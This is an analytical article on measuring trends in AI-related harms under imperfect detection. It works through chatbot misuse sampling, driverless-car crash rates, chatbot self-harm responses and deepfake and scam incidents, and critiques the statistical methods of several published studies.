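Seismologists have faced the same problem for decades. USGS's *Why are we having so many (or so few) earthquakes?* explains that the US Geological Survey's catalogue contains more earthquakes in recent years because there are more instruments, not more earthquakes. New software can have an even larger effect. In northern Chile, the method in *Earthquake Arrival Association with Backprojection and Graph Theory* (2019) found an average of 279 earthquakes a day, compared with 35 in the fullest earlier catalogue and 7 in the one in routine use. An analyst who joined these catalogues end to end would see a large but false rise in seismic activity.

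Changes in procedure can do the same. *Seismicity Patterns* (1999) gives examples of artificial patterns that arose when a seismic network's operators changed how they reported magnitudes or how well they could detect earthquakes. Even a small change in reported magnitudes matters, because earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. If a network starts to assign magnitudes 0.1 too high, it will record about 26% more earthquakes above any fixed threshold. A company that reports only "severe" misuse has a similar problem if its reviewers become stricter.

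Missed events also distort clustering. *Apparent Clustering and Apparent Background Earthquakes Biased by Undetected Seismicity* shows that a single sequence of shocks can look like many separate ones if the small shocks that connect them go undetected. Similarly, a service that misses some of a gang's accounts may mistake one campaign for several independent ones and so understate the margin of error in its estimates.

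Seismologists usually correct for better detection by counting only earthquakes large enough for the network to have recorded them throughout the period. This discards data but makes the years comparable. For earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more, USGS gives a long-term average of about 16 a year, with 6 in 1989 and 23 in 2010. An equivalent threshold for misuse is harder to find, because the most harmful misuse may also be the best hidden.

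The number of confirmed cases in an epidemic depends on how many people get tested, and dividing by the number of tests does not fully correct for this. Suppose a city first tests 10,000 people with symptoms, of whom 20% are infected, and then adds 10,000 people without symptoms, of whom 1% are. Confirmed cases rise from 2,000 to 2,100 and the share of positive tests falls from 20% to 10.5%, even though the number of infected people has not changed. Testing people at random avoids this problem. The number of misuse events per investigated conversation has the same flaw as the share of positive tests, because investigators start with the most suspicious conversations.

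### Labelling a random sample

A company can do the equivalent by drawing conversations at random from all its usage, whether flagged or not, and having trained reviewers label them. This measures the misuse rate directly. Comparing it with the observed rate then gives p. The difficulty is the size of the sample. A count of k events has a relative standard error of about 1/√k, so a standard error of 10% requires 100 misuse events. At 5 events per million, finding them takes

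100 / 0.000005 = 20 million conversations

At one minute per conversation, the reviewers would need about 330,000 hours, or roughly 190 working years. Less ambitious aims need smaller samples:

| Aim, if the true rate is 5 per million | Conversations to label |
|---|---|
| 95% chance of finding at least one misuse event | 0.6 million |
| Standard error of 20% | 5 million |
| Standard error of 10% | 20 million |
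| 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5.0 to 2.5 | 10 million in each quarter |

The reviewers must also recognise misuse. If they miss a third of it, the estimated rate is a third too low, although the trend is still right if the missed share stays constant. Some misuse is hard to recognise from a single conversation. For example, a request for a phishing email can look like ordinary marketing. Reviewers can also mistake harmless use for misuse, so someone should read every positive case a second time. A language model could label millions of conversations cheaply, but it would be another classifier with an unknown detection probability.

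Sampling suspicious conversations more heavily greatly reduces the labelling needed. In the first quarter, the service had 100 million conversations and 500 misuse events. The classifier flagged 200 of these events and missed 300. Suppose 270 of the missed events are among the million unflagged conversations with the highest classifier scores. Labelling 370,000 of that million would find about 100 events and estimate the total of 270 with a standard error of at most 10%.

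A random sample of one million of the other 99 million conversations would probably contain no misuse. But finding none would be compatible with a rate of up to 3 per million, or about 300 missed events across all 99 million. Even with a lot of information about misuse that looks suspicious, the company would know very little about misuse that looks innocent.

### Using the same detector for both periods

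The company can measure the trend without knowing p, as long as p is the same in both periods. It can freeze one version of its classifier, with one threshold, and run it on the stored conversations from both quarters. Suppose reviewers confirm 240 of its flags in the first quarter and 360 in the later one, while usage triples. The rate of confirmed flags falls from 2.4 to 1.2 per million, so the misuse rate halved, whether the classifier catches 10% of misuse or 90%.

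The company must have kept the conversations, including those from accounts it has since banned, or it will undercount misuse in the earlier quarter. The comparison also assumes that the classifier catches the same share of misuse in both quarters, which is harder to ensure. A classifier trained on last year's scams probably misses more of this year's, which would make misuse appear to fall. The company can check by repeating the comparison with its newest classifier, which probably has the opposite bias. If both classifiers show a fall, the conclusion that misuse fell is much safer.

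When the old conversations are gone, the company can run its old and new detectors side by side for a while. Suppose in one month the old detector finds 100 confirmed events and the new one finds 150, with 90 found by both. The new detector is then 1.5 times as sensitive, with a 95% interval from about 1.3 to 1.7. If the new detector produced the 450 flags in the later quarter, the old one would have produced about 300, or 1.0 per million. The rate a year earlier was 2.0 per million, so the misuse rate has halved.

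This assumes that the factor of 1.5 from one month applies to the whole comparison. The new detector must also run silently during the overlap. If its flags lead to bans, the banned users can't commit later offences that the old detector might have caught, so the old detector will look worse than it is.

### Capture-recapture and duplicate reports

Two detectors that work independently can reveal how much both have missed. Ecologists use this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose the service's classifier catches 200 misuse events in the first quarter, reports from victims identify 150, and 60 events are on both lists. The classifier therefore caught 60 of the 150 events that victims reported, or 40%. If it caught the same share of all events, the total is

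N = 200 × 150 / 60 = 500

The two lists contain 290 different events, so both detectors missed about 210 of the estimated 500. The margin of error for the total is roughly ±80. With 100 million conversations, the misuse rate is 5.0 per million. Repeating the exercise a year later would show whether the rate or the detection probability had changed.

Independence is a strong assumption. If clumsy scams are easier for both the classifier and the victims to spot, the overlap is too large and the estimated total too small. If another 500 skilful scams were invisible to both, the lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 500, half the true number. Two classifiers trained on the same data would be a particularly bad pair. So would the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, which according to Mengesha and colleagues probably draw on many of the same sources. Matching errors also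 distort the estimate, which rises to 750 if the company fails to recognise 20 of the 60 shared events.

Repeated reports of one event offer a similar way in. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied residents' complaints to city agencies in New York and Chicago, about fallen trees for example. Few complaints from a neighbourhood may mean few problems or few people who bother to report them. Liu and colleagues prove that their data could not separate the two explanations without the duplicate reports. Their method uses the first report of a problem only as evidence that it exists. It then counts further reports until the city inspects the problem or a fixed period ends:

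reporting rate = number of further reports / total time observed

Some neighbourhoods turned out to report problems three times as fast as others, even after adjusting for the type of problem.

The same method could work for fraudulent websites built with AI. Suppose a hotline follows 100 known sites for an average of 20 days after the first report and receives 200 more reports about them. The reporting rate is 200/2,000, or 0.1 per site per day. At that rate, a site that stays online for 20 days has an 86% chance of at least one report, and a site that disappears after five days has a 39% chance. So if scammers replace their sites more often, reports will capture a smaller share of them.

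The method assumes that people report independently and that unreported sites would attract reports at the same rate as known ones. News coverage violates the first assumption, because newspapers follow each other's stories. The AI Incident Database has 1,114 reports on 296 deepfake incidents, but the repeat reports are better evidence of which stories spread than of how many incidents went unnoticed.

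### Planting test cases

A company can also measure p by planting misuse itself. Its testers hold realistic fraudulent conversations through ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the investigators, and count how many the service catches. If it catches 160 of 400, the detection probability is 0.40, with a margin of about ±0.05. If it catches 240 of 400 a year later, detection has risen to 0.60, and the ratio of misuse rates is

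(1.5 / 0.60) / (2.0 / 0.40) = 0.50

The 95% interval, which allows for chance in both the flags and the tests, runs from about 0.40 to 0.62. The company obtained this result with 800 test conversations, whereas random sampling would have required millions.

The test takes little work because the company already knows which cases are misuse, but the cases it plants may not be typical of real misuse. Testers can imitate only methods they know about, and the service presumably catches those more often than unfamiliar ones, which would make the estimate of p too high. The trend is still correct if real misuse is harder to detect by the same factor in both years, for instance if the service always catches real cases half as often as planted ones. But if engineers train the classifier on the test cases, the trend will be wrong, because detection of planted misuse will improve faster than detection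 of real misuse.

### When detection is known only within a range

Without any of these measurements, or with poor ones, the company can still report bounds. Suppose it is confident only that p was between 0.3 and 0.6 in each quarter. The misuse rate was then between 3.3 and 6.7 per million at first and between 2.5 and 5.0 a year later. The ratio of the two rates is

0.75 × p₁ / p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the detection probabilities in the two quarters. It can be anywhere from 0.375 to 1.5, so misuse per conversation may have fallen by more than 60% or risen by 50%. More flags would not narrow this range.

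Even when detection probabilities are well studied, the bounds on the change in true cases can be wide. The World Health Organization's 95% intervals for the share of tuberculosis cases detected in Brazil, which Stoner and colleagues cite, were 78% to 100% for 2012 and 73% to 99% for 2013. If recorded cases had been identical in the two years, these intervals would allow anything from a 21% fall in true cases to a 37% rise.

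Knowing how p changed is often more useful than knowing its level. If the chatbot company knows that p did not fall, it can conclude that the misuse rate fell by at least 25% (a ratio of at most 0.75), apart from chance. Adding detectors without removing any would support the claim that p did not fall, unless attackers had become better at avoiding them.

The company can also calculate how large a drop in detection would overturn its conclusion. If the detection probability p fell by 25%, from 0.40 to 0.30, the misuse rate did not change. Allowing for chance, a drop to 0.35 is enough for the 95% interval to include no change.

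## What do rates show where exposure can be measured?

Accidents and system failures are easier to measure than misuse because no attacker is trying to hide them. Researchers have calculated rates of such events per unit of exposure for driverless cars, where companies must report their crashes, and for chatbot conversations about self-harm, where almost every figure is an estimate.

### Press reports and official crash reports

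California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its autonomous miles once a year. Abraham and colleagues used these records to check how much press coverage alone reveals. They compared 75 driverless-car incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated July 2014 to February 2025, with 793 state collision reports.

From January 2019, when the two series begin to overlap, the database gained zero to four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123. Press reports can arrive late, so Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series against the other by up to six months. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a two-month shift, and no shift gave a statistically significant result.

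They then sorted the months into six phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion", according to how high the count was and how it had moved over three months. The press and the state records gave the same phase in 15.3% of 85 months. (The dates in the paper span only 74 months, so one of these figures must be wrong.) Chance alone would give 9.7% agreement. Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible:

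κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of zero means agreement no better than chance, and one means perfect agreement. Some disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 46 months, which counts as a separate phase, and the state's record was never in that phase. But in the other 39 months, the phases matched only 13 times. If press reports correspond this loosely to crashes, dividing the reports by miles gives a rate of press coverage more than a rate of crashes.

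Abraham and colleagues argue that experts reading the same press reports can find what the statistics miss. They excluded Teslas, which a human supervises, and identified three turning points: the first Californian incident involving Waymo, the largest driverless-taxi company, in 2016; the arrival of its rival Cruise in 2022; and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. This is weak evidence because the people reading the reports presumably already knew the industry's history. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the turning points also mark changes in how many cars were on the road, and show little about how safely each car drove.

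### Incidents per mile in California

The state's mileage data run from December 2020 to November 2024. Over that period the cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was essentially flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month. The total fall was about 1.1 per million miles, which is large compared with the average of 1.67. Abraham and colleagues attribute the number of incidents to growing deployment rather than growing risk.

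The data do not establish that the rate fell. If the rate had not changed, chance would produce a trend at least this steep, up or down, about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). The implied 95% interval runs from a monthly fall of 0.065 to a monthly rise of 0.019.

With only 39 incidents, a clear result was unlikely. If the cars drove half the miles in each half of the period, with 20 incidents in the first and 19 in the second, the standard error of the log rate ratio would be √(1/20 + 1/19) = 0.32, and the rate would have to fall by almost half for the change to be statistically significant. With 400 events, a fall of 18% would be enough. The state's collision reports would therefore have been a better numerator than the press incidents.

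The incidents and the miles also cover different places, since the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles come only from California. Dividing incidents by miles works only if both come from the same cars on the same roads. Suppose that 8 of the first 20 incidents happened outside California, but only 4 of the last 19 did. With equal mileage in both halves, the calculated rate would fall by 5% while the true Californian rate rose by 25%.

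### Crashes per mile across the United States

Mengesha and colleagues calculated a national crash rate from mandatory crash reports instead of press reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes that occur while an automated driving system is in use or within 30 seconds afterwards. NHTSA recorded 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Crashes almost doubled, but estimated mileage more than tripled, from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles.

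With this many crashes, chance adds little uncertainty to the rate ratio, which is 0.58 with a Poisson interval from about 0.52 to 0.64. The mileage is much less certain. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA declined to add mileage to the reports because it uses them as an early warning of defects, not to compare companies' safety.

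Mengesha and colleagues therefore took cumulative mileage from an industry association, which gave 44 million by June 2023, 70 million a year later and 145 million by May 2025. Interpolation gives the 57 million for 2024. For the rest of 2025 they had to extrapolate from Waymo, which announced its 100 millionth mile in July 2025 and its 200 millionth in February 2026. That puts Waymo at about 170 million by the end of 2025. To get the total for all companies, they divided by Waymo's share of the industry, for which they had two figures, and averaged the results:

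| Waymo's share | All miles to end of 2025 | Miles in 2025 | Crashes per million miles, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 347 million | 234 million | 4.4 |
| Average of both results | 300 million | 187 million | 5.4 |
| 68% | 250 million | 137 million | 7.5 |

The rate falls by 20% to 54% in every row. Waymo's share of miles would have to be about 77% to eliminate the fall. But the 68% is Waymo's share of crash reports, so using it to estimate mileage assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors, which is one of the things a crash rate is meant to measure. Exposure should be taken from a record that does not depend on the events being counted.

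The reporting rules also changed partway through the comparison. Since 16 June 2025, companies have not had to report a minor crash in which another vehicle hit theirs and the damage was probably no more than $1,000. When several companies are involved in the same crash, generally only one now has to report it. Both changes can reduce the number of reports even if the number of crashes stays the same. According to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), the new rules do not meaningfully address underreporting by companies.

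Suppose 70% of the year's miles came after the change and the true crash rate stayed at 9.4. The old rules would then have produced about 1,760 reports in 2025. The new rules could account for the whole drop to 1,021 only if they removed about 60% of the reports due after 16 June, which seems too many. If they removed a quarter, the 2025 rate under the old rules would have been about 6.6, and the fall would shrink from 42% to 30%. Mengesha and colleagues mention duplicate reports as a limitation but do not adjust for the new rules. Counting only crashes that both versions of the rules cover, such as those with an airbag deployment, would avoid the problem, much as seismologists count only the larger earthquakes.

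Driverless cars usually record their crashes in detail. Crashes involving driver-assistance systems, which need an attentive human driver, are harder to track. NHTSA warns that manufacturers of these systems may not learn of a crash unless the owner reports it, and that a company with better data links to its cars may report more crashes for that reason alone. Differences in these companies' crashes per mile would therefore partly reflect how closely each company monitors its cars.

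### Four labels and their uncertainty

Mengesha and colleagues intend their method for many kinds of AI harm. An analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm H and exposure E in two periods, and the directions of E and of H/E determine a label:

| | Harm per unit of exposure falls | Harm per unit of exposure rises |
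|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

If the analyst can't determine one of the directions, the case is "Unclassifiable".

To allow for uncertainty, the analyst chooses a factor u for each of the four estimates. If an estimate is X and u = 2, the true quantity has a 95% chance of lying between half of X and twice X. The quantity follows a log-normal distribution with median X, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of ln(u)/1.96. A computer draws all four quantities at random many times and labels each draw, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat. If the draws differ in the direction of a change, it then moves weight to "Unclassifiable".

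For the national crash data, Mengesha and colleagues used factors of 1.1 for crashes and 1.5 for exposure, which gave weights of 91% to "Mitigating", 6.9% to "Unclassifiable" and 2.1% to "Escalating". They chose the factors by judgement because the method has no formula for them. The crash factor of 1.1 is probably too small given the new reporting rules. In the example where those rules removed a quarter of later reports, the 2025 count would be too low by a factor of 1.2.

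### Chatbots and self-harm

For chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues asked how often AI systems encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when US users sought support. No public source records this, so they built an estimate for 2024 and 2025 in four steps:

1. They took ChatGPT's weekly users, kept the 18% in the United States and scaled up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
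2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users have a relevant conversation each week. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. They assumed that 60% of the responses were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million undesired responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.
4. They divided the responses by the conversations. The rate fell from 0.60 to 0.33.

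OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that "around 0.15% of users active in a given week" have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI calls this an initial analysis and warns that the estimate may change materially, because small differences in measurement have large effects when such conversations are so rare.

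Mengesha and colleagues therefore applied one company's figure from one point in time to every chatbot and every month of a two-year period. They also treated a share of users as a number of conversations, although one person may have several in a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) and *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describe new safeguards but give no newer figure for how common these conversations are, so it is not easy to check whether the share is stable.

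The growth in harm depends heavily on this assumption. If the share had been 0.25% in 2024 and fallen to 0.15% in 2025, there would have been about 4 million undesired responses in both years. The fall in the rate, however, does not depend on it at all, because the 0.15% appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

rate = (users × 0.15% × undesired share) / (users × 0.15%) = undesired share

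The rate for 2024 is 0.60 because that is what the researchers assumed in step 3. For 2025 it is an average of the three assumed shares, weighted by usage. If US users grew steadily from about 75 million to 243 million during the year, the calculation is

0.44 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.36 × 0.08 = 0.33

User numbers affect the rate only through these weights. The researchers calculated the harm from the exposure, so dividing harm by exposure only returns the assumed failure rate. For the cars, crashes and miles came largely from separate records, so dividing them could provide new information.

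The assumed shares come from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, which the company selected because its models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI says the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The real share of undesired responses in 2024 was probably well below 60%, so the totals of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high. The trend could still be right if the share of undesired responses fell by the same proportion in ordinary conversations as in difficult ones.

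OpenAI's other measurements allow a partial check. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives separate scores for conversations about self-harm intent and requests for self-harm instructions, and the company also estimated the improvement in real use:

| Measure | Failures, August 2025 model | Failures, October 2025 model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the estimate | 20% | 8% | 60% |
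| Difficult self-harm conversations | 23% | 9% | 61% |
| Safety test, self-harm intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Safety test, self-harm instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |
| Real use | not given | not given | 65% |

All the measures show a substantial improvement, but they all come from OpenAI, which makes the product. The assumed drop in failures from 60% with the older GPT-4o model to 8% with the October model is harder to support. That is an 87% reduction, whereas clinicians who compared the two models' answers for OpenAI found 52% fewer undesired answers. A 52% reduction would have lowered failures only to about 29% by October, and the rate for 2025 would be between 0.43 and 0.49 instead of 0.33.

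Other chatbots may also have improved less than ChatGPT. If they had a third of the users and stayed at 60% throughout, the overall rate for 2025 would be about 0.42. Mengesha and colleagues point out that most of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, who are also drawn to character chatbots, and recommend analysing these groups separately.

The yearly totals also hide a reversal, because harm rose between the two years but was falling steeply by the end of 2025. On the same assumptions, undesired responses reached about 660,000 a month in July 2025, then fell to about 130,000 in December, roughly the level of January 2024, with seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classification can't detect a spike and reversal within a period.

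Incident databases provide little independent evidence. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but removing duplicates and general stories left one case in 2024 and three in 2025. In the AI Incident Database, the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to at least 10,014, almost entirely because of two entries. One of those entries was based on OpenAI's own disclosure of how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

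With factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the classification gives "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%. The rate falls by more than 5% in about 82% of the draws and rises by more than 5% in about 14%. The method takes the difference, about 69%, as the total weight for the four labels, divides it between "Mitigating" and "Escalating" in the ratio 82 to 14, and gives the remaining weight to "Unclassifiable". The 58.6% is therefore not the probability that the rate fell.

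The simulation also treats harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users or in the 0.15% would mostly cancel out of the rate, but it does not cancel in the simulation. The most important uncertainty is whether OpenAI's difficult test conversations improved at the same pace as real ones, and a wider margin around the totals is a poor substitute for measuring that.

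## What do rates show when the harm is deliberate?

Companies that run driverless cars must report their crashes, and OpenAI tests how its models respond to people in distress, but scammers don't report or measure the harm they cause. Researchers have still tried to relate deliberate harm to some measure of exposure, using a regression for deepfakes, trajectory labels for cyberattacks and scams, and two indices for insurers.

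### A regression for deepfakes

A deepfake is an image, video or voice recording that AI has made to imitate a real person. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, spread over the 103 months from March 2017 to September 2025. They fitted a negative binomial regression with an offset for exposure:

log μ(t) = log E(t) + β₀ + β₁t + β₂t² + β₃M(t)

Here μ(t) is the expected number of incidents in month t, E(t) is exposure and M(t) is the volume of Google searches for "deepfake". The terms in t and t² let the incident rate follow a smooth curve over time.

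Nobody records how many deepfakes people make, so the researchers built the index E(t) from stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users star a project much as they would bookmark it. The index adds up the stars of eight projects, six for swapping faces and two for cloning voices. Each star loses half its weight every 24 months, to allow for tools becoming obsolete. A project that gained 10,000 stars two years ago and none since would count as 5,000.

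None of the three slopes is statistically significant at the 5% level. The slope on t² comes closest (p = 0.055). If real, it would mean that incidents per unit of exposure are accelerating.

For a month with y(t) recorded incidents, Abraham and colleagues defined the excess risk as

log(y(t)/E(t)) − log(μ(t)/E(t)) = log(y(t)/μ(t))

This is positive when there were more incidents than the model predicted. An algorithm called PELT searched the series for change-points, the dates at which its average level shifts. PELT divides a series into segments so as to minimise the squared distances from each segment's mean plus a fixed penalty for every change-point. A higher penalty therefore gives fewer segments. With a penalty of 3, it found three:

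| Period | Incidents per month | Average excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| March 2017 to June 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| July 2020 to February 2022 | 0.3 | −0.83 |
| March 2022 to September 2025 | 6.5 | +0.43 |

Abraham and colleagues measure excess risk in standard deviations from the average of the whole series. They conclude that deepfake risk rose sharply in March 2022, about a year before the raw counts surged, and then stayed above its baseline for 43 consecutive months. They call the change irreversible.

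The pattern of a low period followed by a high one held for half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months, several values of the dispersion parameter and penalties from 3 to 7.5. It also held for any threshold between −0.05 and +0.43 for calling a period "endemic". This last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because −0.05 and +0.43 are the averages of two of the segments, and any threshold between them must classify the segments the same way.

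### The break in March 2022

The 43 months form a single segment with a high average, which is weaker evidence than if every month were high. With a lower penalty, PELT finds five segments, and only the one from January 2023 to January 2025 is clearly elevated, at +0.69. February to September 2025 averaged +0.05, and March to December 2022 averaged about +0.08, as calculated from the segment averages at the two penalties. Both figures are below +0.14, Abraham and colleagues' upper limit for the dormant phase. On this measure, the elevated period may have ended in January 2025, after 25 months.

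The method also partly produces the pattern of a low period followed by a high one. Excess risk averages zero over the whole series, so if it is below zero for years, it must be above zero at some other time. PELT represents every series as a set of steps, so even a gradual rise appears as a step.

The regression may even have removed the most important increase before the search for change-points began. If t is in years, as the size of the coefficients suggests, the two trend terms alone raise the predicted incidents per unit of exposure about 5.5-fold between mid-2021 and September 2025. Excess risk excludes this growth in the rate.

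The early part of the series depends on very few incidents. There were only about 14 in the first 60 months, so most months had none. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so those months need a substitute value, and their excess risk then changes only when the model's prediction does. In the other months, each incident has a large effect on the logarithm. One incident when the model predicted 0.5 gives the same excess risk as 20 when it predicted 10. The supposed break came when the database was still gaining fewer than one deepfake incident a month.

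The date of the break is not stable either. In the test of different half-lives, the break fell in February 2022 at 6 or 12 months and in September 2021 at 24 months, although the main analysis also uses 24 months. With five segments, excess risk doesn't exceed the dormant limit until January 2023.

A break in 2023 would better fit the cause Abraham and colleagues propose, which is the release of Roop and FaceFusion, two free face-swapping programs. In their list of projects, they credit Roop with a viral explosion of deepfakes in 2023, and both programs appear to date from the middle of that year. The programs can hardly have caused a rise that began more than a year earlier.

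The dispersion parameter α, which sets how much the counts may vary around the prediction, raises another problem. The lowest value tested, α = 0.5, fit best, and it makes the recorded counts about 200,000 times more probable than the main model's value of 1.5 does. Abraham and colleagues chose 1.5 because lower values left residuals too smooth for PELT to be useful. If a better-fitting model leaves little for PELT to find, that is a reason to doubt the break. However, they found the same low-then-high pattern with α = 0.5, so the pattern does not depend on this choice alone.

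### Stars and searches

A star on GitHub indicates that an account holder was interested in a project, but it does not show that anyone downloaded the project or used it to make a deepfake. One scammer can make thousands of fakes without starring anything, and the index does not include people who use commercial apps and websites. Abraham and colleagues accept that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not risk per use.

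The sample also consists of the eight projects that were most popular in December 2025, so it omits any project that was popular in 2018 and has since disappeared. This makes early exposure look too low and the early incident rate too high.

The researchers introduced a less obvious error when they rescaled the index to run from 10 to 100 to make it easier to read. An offset has to be proportional to exposure, and rescaling to a fixed range breaks that proportionality, although multiplying by a constant would not. Suppose the weighted stars grew from 2,000 to 200,000. Exposure then grew a hundredfold but the rescaled index only tenfold, so the missing factor of ten will appear in the model's estimates as a rise in the incident rate.

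Even allowing for rounding, incidents per unit of the index were at least five times as high in 2025 as at the start. Recorded incidents grew from 0.2 a month before mid-2020 to 13.2 a month in 2025, while the index, which has a fixed range, can have grown at most tenfold. Abraham and colleagues suggest that from February 2025, incidents per unit of tool availability had returned to their baseline, because excess risk was close to zero. But exposure cancels out of excess risk, as the formula shows, so a value near zero means only that the count was close to what the model, including its rising trend, predicted.

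The search covariate is flawed because incidents themselves prompt searches, as the Taylor Swift deepfake of January 2024 did. Star counts may have the same flaw, since news about a deepfake tool probably brings it more stars. The covariate and the offset would then respond to the same publicity.

The paper's conclusions about policy have the weakest support. Abraham and colleagues compared excess risk in the three months before and after each of 22 laws, company policies and other initiatives. After TikTok updated its rules in August 2020, excess risk fell by 1.78 standard deviations (p = 0.002 after a correction for multiple tests). After Facebook launched a competition to detect deepfakes in December 2019, excess risk rose by 1.77 (p = 0.006). The researchers call these comparisons descriptive but still conclude that rules on individual platforms can suppress deepfakes. At 0.2 or 0.3 incidents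 a month, each six-month comparison would typically contain one or two incidents, far too few to show that a policy worked.

The counts are also of limited use for predicting future incidents. Three forecasting methods predicted averages of 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the year after September 2025.

### Cyberattacks on financial companies

In *A simple classification of AI incident trajectories*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how many large financial companies suffer AI-enabled cyberattacks each year, using the framework they also applied to driverless cars and chatbots. They concluded that the trend was unclassifiable, both in the original paper and in a later version.

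Counting the attacks is difficult. The later version compares the year to October 2024 with the year after it. The AI Incident Database had one matching incident in the first year and two in the second, and the OECD monitor had three and four. These numbers are too small to show a trend, so Mengesha and colleagues turned to the annual data breach report published by Verizon, a telecoms company. The report pools cases from investigators, police and insurers. Breaches in finance and insurance rose from 927 to 1,300, but those at companies with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50. The researchers attributed the fall to noise and changes in who contributes data. The size of the company is unknown in about 70% of the cases.

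The 40% rise for the whole financial sector is not firm evidence of more attacks, because wider coverage in Verizon's data could account for all of it. Breaches in that data rose by about 80% across all sectors, from 12,195 to more than 22,000, so the financial sector's share fell.

Verizon's figures also don't separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. Mengesha and colleagues assume that practically all sophisticated attacks on financial companies now involve AI in some way. If so, a count of AI-enabled attacks is the same as a count of attacks and can't show how much AI contributed. The trend would also be wrong if the share of attacks using AI rose between the two years.

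For exposure, the earlier version used the number of financial companies with at least 1,000 employees, which is about 2,000 worldwide and roughly constant. The later version requires the number of attempted attacks, including those that failed and those that nobody noticed. This is closer to a count of opportunities, but no such figure exists. In Verizon's data, 87% of incidents at large financial companies in the first year and 96% in the second were breaches, in which data was disclosed. Attackers surely don't succeed that often, and Mengesha and colleagues think that companies deal with most failed attacks internally and call in outside investigators only after a breach.

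They see this as a general problem with deliberate harm, because attackers don't disclose what they do and failed attacks usually leave no public record. Without a record of those failures, we can't tell whether a rise in breaches comes from more attempts or a higher success rate. For driverless cars, by contrast, uneventful miles are recorded along with crashes.

### Deepfake and voice-clone scams

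The choice of denominator changed the result for deepfake investment scams. In the earlier version, Mengesha and colleagues counted all US adults who use the internet, about 249 million people, as exposed. This number hardly changes, so rising harm meant a rising rate, and they labelled the trend "Escalating". In the later version, they defined exposure as the number of scam attempts and judged the trend unclassifiable, though they thought "Mitigating" more likely than not.

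Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose about 1.5-fold, from roughly 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. If deepfake scams grew at the same pace, the two definitions give very different rates:

| Denominator | Growth in denominator | Change in victims per unit |
|---|---|---|
| US adults online | none | +50% |
| Scam attempts | doubled | −25% |
| Scam attempts | tripled | −50% |

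Security companies' figures suggest that attempts are growing quickly. One company reports four times as many deepfakes detected worldwide in 2024 as in 2023, and another reports a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts at call centres from 2024 to 2025. Mengesha and colleagues do not calculate a rate from these figures because neither figure measures investment scams aimed at Americans.

Both rates would be useful. A consumer agency needs to know how many people in the population lose money, while the number of victims per attempt shows how well the scams work. If the number per attempt is falling, people may be learning to spot deepfakes, as Mengesha and colleagues suggest. But cheap fakes also let scammers contact more people who were never likely to pay, which would lower the number per attempt even if nobody had become more careful.

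The number of victims is also uncertain. Only about 4,400 of the 73,000 complaints mention AI, and there is no matching figure for 2024 because the FBI report first gave AI its own section for 2025. Some victims will not have realised that a video was fake, and most never complain. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 found that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles consumer complaints. In the AI Incident Database, the 21 matching incidents for 2025 imply between 23 and 970,166 cases of harm. That range spans more than four orders of magnitude, and the framework's rule is to abstain when a plausible range spans more than two.

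In voice-clone fraud, the scammer imitates someone the victim trusts, such as a relative in trouble. The earlier version labels this "Escalating" too, and the later version leaves the case out. Matching incidents rose from 11 in 2022 and 2023 to 101 in 2024 and 2025. The denominator, the roughly 257 million US adults a scammer could reach by phone, is again nearly constant. This "rate" therefore grew ninefold because the number of recorded incidents did, and it has all the weaknesses of a raw count.

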